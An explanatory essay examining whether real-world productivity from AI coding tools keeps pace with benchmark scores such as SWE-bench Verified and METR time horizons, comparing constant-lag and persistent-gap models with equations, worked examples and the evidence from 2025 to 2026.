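# Does real-world usefulness catch up with AI coding benchmarks? Constant-lag and persistent-gap models

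## What coding benchmarks measure and what productivity means

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automated grader, usually a set of tests, that decides whether an AI's code counts as correct. AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model. Forecasters use these scores to estimate how soon AI will write most software or carry out AI research without people. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how closely higher scores correspond to more useful help for working programmers.

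In early 2025 the link between benchmark scores and productivity looked weak. In February Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved about 62% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without human help. The benchmark's tasks come from real open-source projects. Yet in a randomised experiment run in the first half of that year by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already noted that capabilities were rising very fast in some sense, but that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

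One explanation is a constant lag, in which real-world usefulness trails benchmark scores by a fixed number of months. If so, developers in 2025 were getting the usefulness that matches an older, lower score, and they would get the benefit of the 2025 scores after the same delay.

In the persistent-gap model, usefulness grows more slowly than benchmark performance or levels off below it, so the delay keeps growing. The cause would be differences between benchmark tasks and real work that a better score does not remove, such as unclear goals or code that other people have to maintain.

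"Constant-lag" and "persistent-gap" are descriptive labels, and most people who hold these positions put them in other words. The disagreement has lasted through several generations of models. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmark extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google and argued that the gap between them was growing every month. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures in the same detail.

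### SWE-bench Verified

Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that someone filed with a software project. The AI receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (all of the project's code) from before the issue was addressed. After the AI edits the code, the grader runs tests that the AI has not seen. Some of these tests failed until the project's developers fixed the issue, and the AI's edits must make them pass. The others already passed and must still pass. The issue counts as resolved if all the tests pass, and the score is the share of issues resolved.

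The tasks come from large repositories such as django, a framework for building websites, and matplotlib, a plotting library. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain, the benchmark's makers kept only issues that were well specified and that a program could check. This makes the score cheap to compute and hard to argue with. It also takes out the vaguely worded request, which is a good part of what programmers deal with in an ordinary week. And nobody reads the code. A patch that passes the tests but duplicates an existing function, or that the next developer will struggle to understand, scores the same as a clean one. (Faulty tests, and tasks that models had already met in training, distort the scores further.)

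### How METR computes a time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being useful once models approach 100%. Kwa and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, normally 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

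For the original paper, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR had no usable human times, researchers estimated the length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and an automated grader marked each attempt as a pass or a failure.

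The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h and β are two numbers that the regression chooses for each AI. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

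In a made-up example, an AI attempts three tasks ten times each. Two people finish the middle task, one in 40 minutes and one in 90, so the geometric mean is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. The other two tasks have geometric means of 15 minutes and 4 hours. The AI passes eight times on the shortest task, five times on the middle one and twice on the longest. The curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly, giving 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80% at 15 minutes, 50% at one hour and 20% at four hours. This AI has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

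An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour job. In a note that METR published nine months after the paper, one of its main authors wrote that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automating them is worthwhile, and that METR's suite is far too small to measure horizons at 99%.

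### The trend, and where the measurement runs out

METR revised its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. In March 2026, it corrected a modelling mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the horizons of recent models. The first three rows below are from the January revision. The others are corrected values, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file.

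| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

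The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In January METR put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the fastest by about 17. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days.

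The suite is now too easy for the best models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. They are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the tasks, only a few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve determine its 50% point.

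An analysis METR published in March 2026 shows how fragile time-horizon estimates can be. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Even counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowers the 50% horizon, to 9 hours, because better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. The same change nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

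The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that he could not test and that could change the doubling time.

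A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how the difficulty of a task for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. In the range from about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are not much harder for an AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so most of the growth between them was within the range where difficulty rises little.

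METR has since begun to raise the ceiling with a new set of measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on work that requires judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This result shows that a gap existed in late 2026, but not whether it is closing, which would require giving the same task to several generations of models.

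### Whose hours the horizon counts

The people whose task times METR uses are skilled. Most attended leading universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. But they have never seen the code before, and they have no colleague who can explain why it was written the way it was. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an established professional's work.

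Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to make a small set of changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held generally, a task at the edge of a two-hour horizon would take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A handful of changes in one organisation's repositories cannot establish a general ratio, but it is unsurprising that the maintainers were faster. The gap matters to the puzzle of early 2025 because the published horizon overstates AI ability most for experienced developers working on familiar projects.

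How task times are estimated can also affect the measured trend. The time labels in SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from those labels, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the labels understate how long contractors need for the easiest issues, which would make the older, weaker models look worse than they were and the growth since then look faster.

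### Four meanings of productivity

"Real-world productivity" can mean at least four things, and a gap between benchmark and reality on one of them need not hold on another.

In the sense closest to what benchmarks measure, productivity means that an AI produces acceptable code without human repair. The AI works alone, as it does on SWE-bench Verified, but the project's maintainers judge its code. The natural measure is the maintainer merge rate, the share of proposed changes they would accept. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than algorithmically.

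Time saved per task, unlike a benchmark score, also depends on the time a person spends working with the AI. It is measured by uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's speed, with 1 meaning no effect. Suppose a job takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and an AI gets it right half the time. If describing the job and checking the answer takes 10 minutes, and the developer starts again from scratch after a failure, the job takes an average of 10 + (0.5 × 60) = 40 minutes, an uplift of 1.5. If describing and checking takes 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. The AI's success rate is 50% in both cases. This is why the METR author quoted above says that nobody can convert a time horizon into a speed-up without records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. It is also why an AI can score well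 on a benchmark and still slow developers down, without either measurement being wrong.

A team's output is what it finishes in a month or a quarter, and programming is only part of that work. If programming takes 40% of a team's time and AI doubles its speed, the same work takes 80% as long, and output rises by at most 25%. The increase may be smaller because somebody else has to review the code that one person now produces faster, and a study that times only the author will miss the time spent on review.

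Productivity can also mean the speed of research, which matters most to forecasts of AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are success rates on tasks and don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. OpenAI also describes people as central to the process.

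Two figures from Anthropic differ widely because they measure different things. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their main findings. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over roughly the same period, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index grew at 1.9 times their earlier rate. This second figure measures how fast the models improve on benchmarks rather than how much staff get done, so it is open to the same doubt about what benchmark progress is worth. Outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community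 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

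## The two models written as equations

Two time horizons are enough to state both models. B(t) is the benchmark horizon in month t, as METR estimates it. R(t) is the real-work horizon, the length of task from ordinary work that the best AI available in month t completes half the time, to the standard that the work requires. If both grow at a steady rate, then

B(t) = B0 · 2^(t/dB)

R(t) = R0 · 2^(t/dR)

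where B0 and R0 are the horizons in month 0, and dB and dR are the doubling times in months. (Here t is a date, whereas in METR's success curve it was the length of a task.) The gap factor G is B/R, and G0 is its value in month 0. The lag L is the number of months since the benchmark horizon was as long as the real-work horizon is now, so R(t) = B(t − L).

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field. It did not know how large the gap was, or whether the two differ by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement.

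### A constant ratio is a constant lag

Suppose that the doubling times are equal, so dB = dR = d. The gap factor then keeps its starting value. To grow by a factor of G, the benchmark horizon needs log2(G) doublings, and each takes d months. The lag is therefore

L = d · log2(G)

which is constant too. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for the horizon, B and R are parallel straight lines, G is the vertical distance between them and L is the horizontal distance.

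If the doubling time is 7 months, a gap factor of 2 corresponds to a lag of 7 months, a factor of 4 to 14 months, and a factor of 10 to about 23 months. METR used this arithmetic in 2025 to argue that its forecasts were robust, because even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10, the date at which AI reached a given ability would move by only about two years. If the doubling time is 4 months, a factor of 10 corresponds to a lag of only 13 months.

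So a claim that sounds like a persistent gap can be a constant lag. Someone who thinks the real-work horizon is and always will be a tenth of the benchmark horizon is predicting that developers will get today's benchmark performance in about two years. On this view, the gap in hours keeps widening. With a gap factor of 4, horizons of 4 hours and 1 hour become 32 hours and 8 hours after three doublings, so the difference grows from 3 hours to 24 while the lag stays at two doubling times.

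METR found a pattern like this when it compared different kinds of benchmark. In early 2025 the time horizon for computer use (operating websites and desktop programs) was roughly 50 times shorter than for software and mathematics. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark whose tasks typically take people less than two minutes, AI systems scored only a little over 40% when the research institute Epoch AI examined it. But the computer-use horizon was doubling about as fast as the others, so the lag was roughly constant even though the gap factor was very large. METR therefore described computer use as about two years behind, which agrees with the formula's result of 4 · log2(50) ≈ 23 months.

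A demand for higher reliability can also produce a constant lag. For an AI with 50% horizon h and slope β, the horizon at success rate p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

as METR (2026) derives from its success curve. When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 98% horizon is one forty-ninth of it. At a 7-month doubling time, a job that needs 80% reliability is then 14 months behind the 50% horizon, and a job that needs 98% is more than three years behind. These lags stay fixed as long as β does.

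Some evidence suggests that β is stable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time, 204 days compared with 207. METR also tested several curves on held-out tasks, and the curve that gave every AI the same slope predicted best. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so their similar doubling times are weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

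Some forecasters estimate the gap directly as a length of time. The "benchmarks-and-gaps" method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* first estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and then how much longer it will take to develop a system that can handle real-world work.

### Slower growth and ceilings

The two true alternatives to constant lag are that the real-work horizon may double more slowly than the benchmark horizon, or that it may stop growing at some ceiling.

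To find the lag under slower growth, put the formulas for B and R into R(t) = B(t − L) and take logarithms to base 2:

log2(R0) + t/dR = log2(B0) + (t − L)/dB

Multiplying by dB and solving for L gives

L(t) = t · (1 − dB/dR) + dB · log2(G0)

The last term is the lag in month 0. The other term is zero when the doubling times are equal and grows with time when dR is longer than dB. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months and the real-work horizon every 7, the lag grows by 3/7 of a month each month, or about 5 months a year. (If dR is shorter than dB, the lag shrinks and real-world usefulness catches up.)

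Once the real-work horizon reaches a ceiling, the lag grows by a month every month. If the horizon stops at 4 hours, for example, the lag from then on is the time since the benchmark horizon passed 4 hours. Unreliability on easy tasks would create such a ceiling for some jobs. METR notes that AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If an AI fails 3% of tasks no matter how short they are, it has no 98% horizon, and a longer 50% horizon does not help with a job that needs 98% reliability.

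In the made-up example below, each model starts with a benchmark horizon of 4 hours and a real-work horizon of 1 hour. The benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months. The real-work horizon doubles every 4 months under constant lag, every 7 months under slower growth, and every 4 months up to a limit of 4 hours under a ceiling.

| Month | Benchmark horizon | Constant lag: real-work horizon, lag | Slower growth: real-work horizon, lag | Ceiling: real-work horizon, lag |
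|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 1 hour, 8 months | 1 hour, 8 months | 1 hour, 8 months |
| 12 | 32 hours | 8 hours, 8 months | 3.3 hours, 13 months | 4 hours, 12 months |
| 24 | 256 hours | 64 hours, 8 months | 10.8 hours, 18 months | 4 hours, 24 months |

The models make identical predictions for month 0, so a study of a single generation of AI cannot provide evidence for one over another, however large a gap it finds. After a year, the slower-growth and ceiling models still make almost the same predictions. In the long run they differ greatly, because the real-work horizon eventually reaches any given length under slower growth but not under a ceiling.

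When the doubling times differ, the delay also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. In month 0, the real-work horizon equals what the benchmark horizon was 8 months earlier. Under constant lag, the real-work horizon will also take 8 months to reach the current benchmark horizon of 4 hours. Under slower growth, it needs two doublings of 7 months each, or 14 months. In that case, a forecaster who added the measured lag of 8 months to the date of a benchmark result would predict the matching real-work result six months too early.

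METR's comparison across fields includes one case of much slower growth, Tesla's self-driving software, with an estimated doubling time of about 20 months. Compared with a benchmark that doubles every 4 months, that rate would add almost 10 months of lag a year. The Tesla series was the only one in the comparison that did not come from a benchmark, but driving is too different from programming for it to be strong evidence about coding. METR found no field in which growth had stalled, but it had data on very few fields with short horizons and did not know whether those would catch up or stagnate.

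### When the benchmark speeds up

A constant lag is equivalent to a constant ratio only while the doubling time is steady. If progress on the benchmark accelerates, a constant lag makes the gap factor rise.

If real work lags the benchmark by a constant 7 months and the benchmark horizon doubles every 7 months, the benchmark is one doubling ahead and the gap factor is 2. If the benchmark's doubling time then drops to 4 months, real work still takes 7 months to reach the level the benchmark had at the time of the drop. The benchmark doubles 7/4 = 1.75 times in those 7 months, so the gap factor rises to 2^1.75, or about 3.4, and stays there.

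During those seven months, real work is still repeating the slower growth from before the change. A researcher who measured both horizons would find the benchmark horizon doubling every 4 months and the real-work horizon every 7, as in the example of slower growth. In both models the gap factor is 2.6 halfway through this period and 3.4 at the end. The models differ only after that. At 14 months, the gap factor is still 3.4 under constant lag, but it is 5.7 if real work keeps doubling every 7 months.

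This matters for the evidence from 2024 to 2026 because METR's estimated doubling time is shorter since 2024 than since 2023. If part of that acceleration is real, the constant-lag model predicts a rising gap factor for a while.

An acceleration also shows whether the lag or the gap factor is constant. If the gap factor had stayed at 2 in the example, the lag would have fallen from 7 months to 4. One would expect a constant gap factor if the gap exists because real jobs demand more of the AI, such as higher reliability. A constant lag is more natural if people need time to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them.

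### Percentage scores

Many comparisons use percentages instead of horizons. They compare the share of tasks that pass the tests with the share that people accept. In percentages, a constant lag can look like a gap that widens and later narrows.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A logistic curve has this shape, and on it the logarithm of the odds of success rises at a constant rate. This logarithm is measured in logits, and an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by 2 logits a year and that success on real work follows the same curve one year later.

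| Time | Benchmark score | Success on real work | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 1 year | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 1.5 years | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 2.5 years | 95% | 73% | 22 |

The lag is one year in every row, and real work's underlying rate of improvement relative to the benchmark doesn't change, but the gap in points more than quadruples and then halves. Over the first year, the benchmark gains 38 points and real work gains 10, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that real work improves more slowly. Between 1.5 and 2.5 years, the benchmark gains 22 points and real work gains 46, which could be mistaken for rapid catching up. So a gap that widens in points, such as the one METR reports between automated tests and maintainers' decisions, does not refute constant lag.

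It would also be a mistake to assume that a stable gap means a stable lag. If the gap had stayed at 46 points while the benchmark went from 73% to 95%, success on real work would have reached only 49%. The benchmark was at 49% about a year and a half earlier, so the lag would have grown by six months.

### What a test needs

To avoid both errors, researchers have to measure the lag horizontally. They take today's result on real work and count the months since the benchmark gave the same result. Then they repeat this for later models to see whether the lag changes.

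The horizontal reading also gives a more precise estimate now that METR's suite is too easy for the best models. Suppose a study in February 2026 had found a real-work horizon of two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a benchmark horizon of about 12 hours that month, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the gap factor would be 6 but could be anything from 2.7 to 30. METR's benchmark horizon passed two hours with o3 in April 2025, though given the intervals for the models around it, the crossing could have happened between February and August. The lag would therefore be 10 months, with a range of 6 to 12. The lag estimate is more precise than the gap factor because it depends on an older benchmark result, from the range where METR had plenty of tasks.

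This reading works only if the task times on both sides come from the same kind of person. Suppose a job takes m minutes for someone who knows the code and m + 30 for an outsider, who needs half an hour to read into it. Over 16 months, an AI's horizon rises from 10 minutes to 160, measured in the time of people who know the code, so it doubles every 4 months. In outsiders' time, the same progress is a rise from 40 minutes to 190, with a doubling time of about 7 months. If researchers timed insiders for the benchmark and outsiders for the real work, they would wrongly conclude that the AI was improving more slowly on real work. METR suspects that something similar partly explains the very short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified.

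The tasks used to measure B must also stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January 2026, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If the real-work horizon doubled every 7 months, the lag would grow by 2.7 months a year with the old doubling time and by 4.6 months a year with the new one. METR considers the new suite better, but the difference shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the estimated lag.

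Researchers who have only an overall percentage score can convert it to a time horizon if they know roughly how long the tasks take people. METR did this by assuming a typical slope and finding the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of 2. But the errors grow when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and they can distort the trend. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the shortcut gave faster growth than the full method because the true slope was much steeper than the assumed one.

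Some work has no horizon. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs did not depend significantly on price, although one would expect expensive jobs to be longer and harder. If length does not predict success either, a single number R cannot describe an AI's performance on such jobs, and the percentage of jobs completed is the better measure.

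A test also needs several generations of models, at least three if it is to tell slower growth from a ceiling. And when the evidence is about developers' speed, it needs a stated link from horizon to uplift. The earlier example of a one-hour job supplies one. If the job takes T minutes by hand, describing and checking take c minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p,

uplift = T / (c + (1 − p) · T)

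With T = 60, c = 10 and METR's curve with a slope of 1, the uplift depends on the real-work horizon as follows.

| Real-work horizon | Success rate on a one-hour job | Average time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 58 minutes | 1.03 |
| 30 minutes | 33% | 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 30 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 22 minutes | 2.7 |
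| 8 hours | 89% | 17 minutes | 3.6 |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grows 32-fold and uplift rises by a factor of 3.5. Uplift on this job can never exceed 6, because the ten minutes of describing and checking remain even if the AI always succeeds. So uplift can level off while the real-work horizon keeps doubling, and flat uplift measurements alone are not evidence of a ceiling on what AI can do. Flat uplift may still matter just as much as such a ceiling to an employer who wants faster work.

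The formula is a simplification and could err in either direction. Developers can hand over longer jobs as the AI improves, which raises the limit. But a METR researcher points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Calculating a lag still requires some formula linking uplift to the benchmark horizon, so that an uplift of 1.2 can be matched to a particular month.

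### How much data would separate the models

Doubling times of 4 and 7 months lead to very different forecasts, but they are hard to tell apart within a year. In 12 months, a horizon that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold and one that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold, so the gap factor grows only about 2.4-fold. That is less than the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate, since METR's 95% intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each span a factor of about 4.

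Suppose that researchers estimate B and R for one model now and for another model a year later, and that each of the four estimates has a 95% interval spanning a factor of 4 (two doublings). Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.51 doublings. If the errors are independent, the change in the gap has a standard error of √4 × 0.51 = 1.02 doublings. The true change is 12/4 − 12/7 = 1.29 doublings, only about 1.3 times the standard error, so the study would find a statistically significant widening (at the 5% level) roughly one time in four. To have an 80% chance, it would need models released about 27 months apart.

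In practice the errors are correlated, which makes the change in horizon easier to measure. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizon of every model, and much of that error cancels when researchers compare models on the same tasks. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single horizon. If reusing the same tasks halved the standard error of the change, the one-year study would succeed about seven times in ten. Including more models also makes the estimate more precise. With 14 models, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would be precise enough to tell 4 months from 7.

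Real-work studies usually cover far fewer models and tasks than benchmarks do. When METR converted its maintainers' decisions into time horizons, the interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 to 2 months.

More precise measurement does not remove errors that grow with the AI's ability. According to METR, reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Suppose the newest model's horizon should be 35% lower and last year's is correct. An apparent eightfold rise over the year is then a 5.2-fold rise, and the doubling time is 5 months instead of 4. Against real work that doubles every 7 months, the lag would grow by 3.4 months a year instead of 5. Random error in the human task times could also exaggerate the rise, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be the ones whose times METR has overestimated.

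### What each model predicts

Some measures cannot distinguish the constant-lag model from the persistent-gap model, even with unlimited data, because they are already near their maximum. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared developers' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in the week before and the week after they switched to a newer Claude model. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on a coding benchmark, but the share of pull requests merged within seven days did not rise significantly. That share was already 94.5% before the switch, and 84% of the developers had all their pull requests merged, so no model of the gap would predict a large rise.

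The short period is also a limitation. If the lag comes from the time people need to change how they work, the constant-lag model predicts little or no effect in the first week. Hua also counted each developer's merged pull requests per week, a measure with no upper limit. Developers who switched gained 2.4% relative to those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is better evidence against a large immediate benefit, but it does not show whether the benefit arrives months later.

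The predictions below assume that the benchmark horizon keeps growing and that researchers measure several generations of models in the same way.

| Evidence | Constant lag | Slower growth | Ceiling | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same code judged by tests and by maintainers | The maintainer merge rate repeats the test score's curve a fixed number of months later | The merge rate keeps rising, but matches an ever older test score | The merge rate levels off below the rate for human code | Gaps in percentage points widen and then narrow even when the lag is constant |
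| Time horizons on tidy and messy tasks | Both have the same doubling time, and messy tasks have a shorter horizon | The horizon on messy tasks doubles more slowly | The horizon on messy tasks stops growing | An acceleration on tidy tasks looks like slower growth on messy ones until the lag has passed |
| Experiments that time developers with and without AI | Uplift matches the benchmark horizon of a fixed number of months ago | Uplift rises, but matches an ever older benchmark horizon | Uplift stops rising even on jobs where describing and checking take little time | Describing and checking limit uplift under every model |
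| Developers' estimates of their own uplift | The same as in experiments, if developers misjudge by a constant factor | The same as in experiments, on the same condition | The same as in experiments, on the same condition | Developers' errors may change as they get used to the tools |
| Merged code, releases and other output | Output rises a fixed time after the benchmark does | Output responds later to each new benchmark gain | Output stops responding to benchmark gains | Some measures are already near their maximum, and review or other work may limit output |
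| Success on real research tasks at AI companies | Success at each task length follows the benchmark after a fixed delay | The delay grows with each generation | Success levels off below the benchmark | Staff may give harder tasks to better models |

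## Arguments that the gap will close and arguments that it will stay

People's views on which of these predictions is likely depend mostly on what they think causes the gap. The disagreement came up in April 2025 in a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, expected superhuman autonomous AI coders by 2030 and gave a 50% chance of having them by mid-2028. To find a test that would separate his forecast from a sceptic's, he asked whether METR's time horizons would level off over the next year or grow at least fourfold. The sceptic accepted the test, but another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, did not think it would settle anything.

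Ruthenis could well imagine METR's trend continuing, so that 21 months later the best model would beat the eight-hour tasks. But he did not expect that model to produce a day's worth of a software engineer's output, even with the information on the engineer's workstation, at least not reliably and not for coding in general. He allowed for exceptions in narrow fields and for occasional successes on any task. He expected real-world horizons to grow too, but more slowly, with performance "increasingly lagging behind" the benchmark.

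The benchmark half can already be checked, although the 21 months run to January 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, was about 12 hours, six times its estimate for o3. So the trend continued faster than Ruthenis had supposed, and Kokotajlo's fourfold test came out in his favour. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who had since joined METR wrote that software predictions made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

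The half about real work is much harder to check, because that requires something like the workstation test on several generations of models, but one informed estimate counts against it. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. He also judged that this factor did not seem to be growing rapidly.

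Some sceptics expected less progress on the benchmark as well. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, objected that METR's line had few points on it and doubted that AI could do an hour's worth of thinking on most questions of practical relevance. In the comments, its author added that progress seemed to be slowing and would stall at a ceiling if that continued. A note at the top of the post now reads "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!", without specifying which arguments failed.

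### One general ability or many trained ones

The simplest argument that usefulness will catch up is that benchmarks and real work draw on the same general ability. Real work may be harder, but whatever improves a new model at one should improve it at the other. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, commented on *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in reply to a reader who expected slower progress on benchmarks that came closer to measuring economic output. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates", which means a constant lag if the doubling time is steady.

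There is some evidence that progress in different fields has a common cause. When METR compared fields in 2025, science questions, mathematics contests and software all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times between 2 and 6 months. Scores on different benchmarks also correlate strongly, which is why Epoch AI can combine them into a single index. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlation. Models may have an underlying general capability, something like IQ in humans. Or companies may work on many fields at once, buying training data for each, because they want every release to improve in all of them. If the second explanation is right, there is no reason to expect AI to improve as fast at work that nobody trains it for.

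The opposing argument is that much of the recent progress in coding models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well, so it works best where a program can do the scoring. Kwa himself made the opposite forecast on this basis in April 2025, in the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. He guessed that horizons would double every 3 to 4 months on well-defined tasks and every 7 months on more realistic ones. With doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months, the lag would grow by six months a year.

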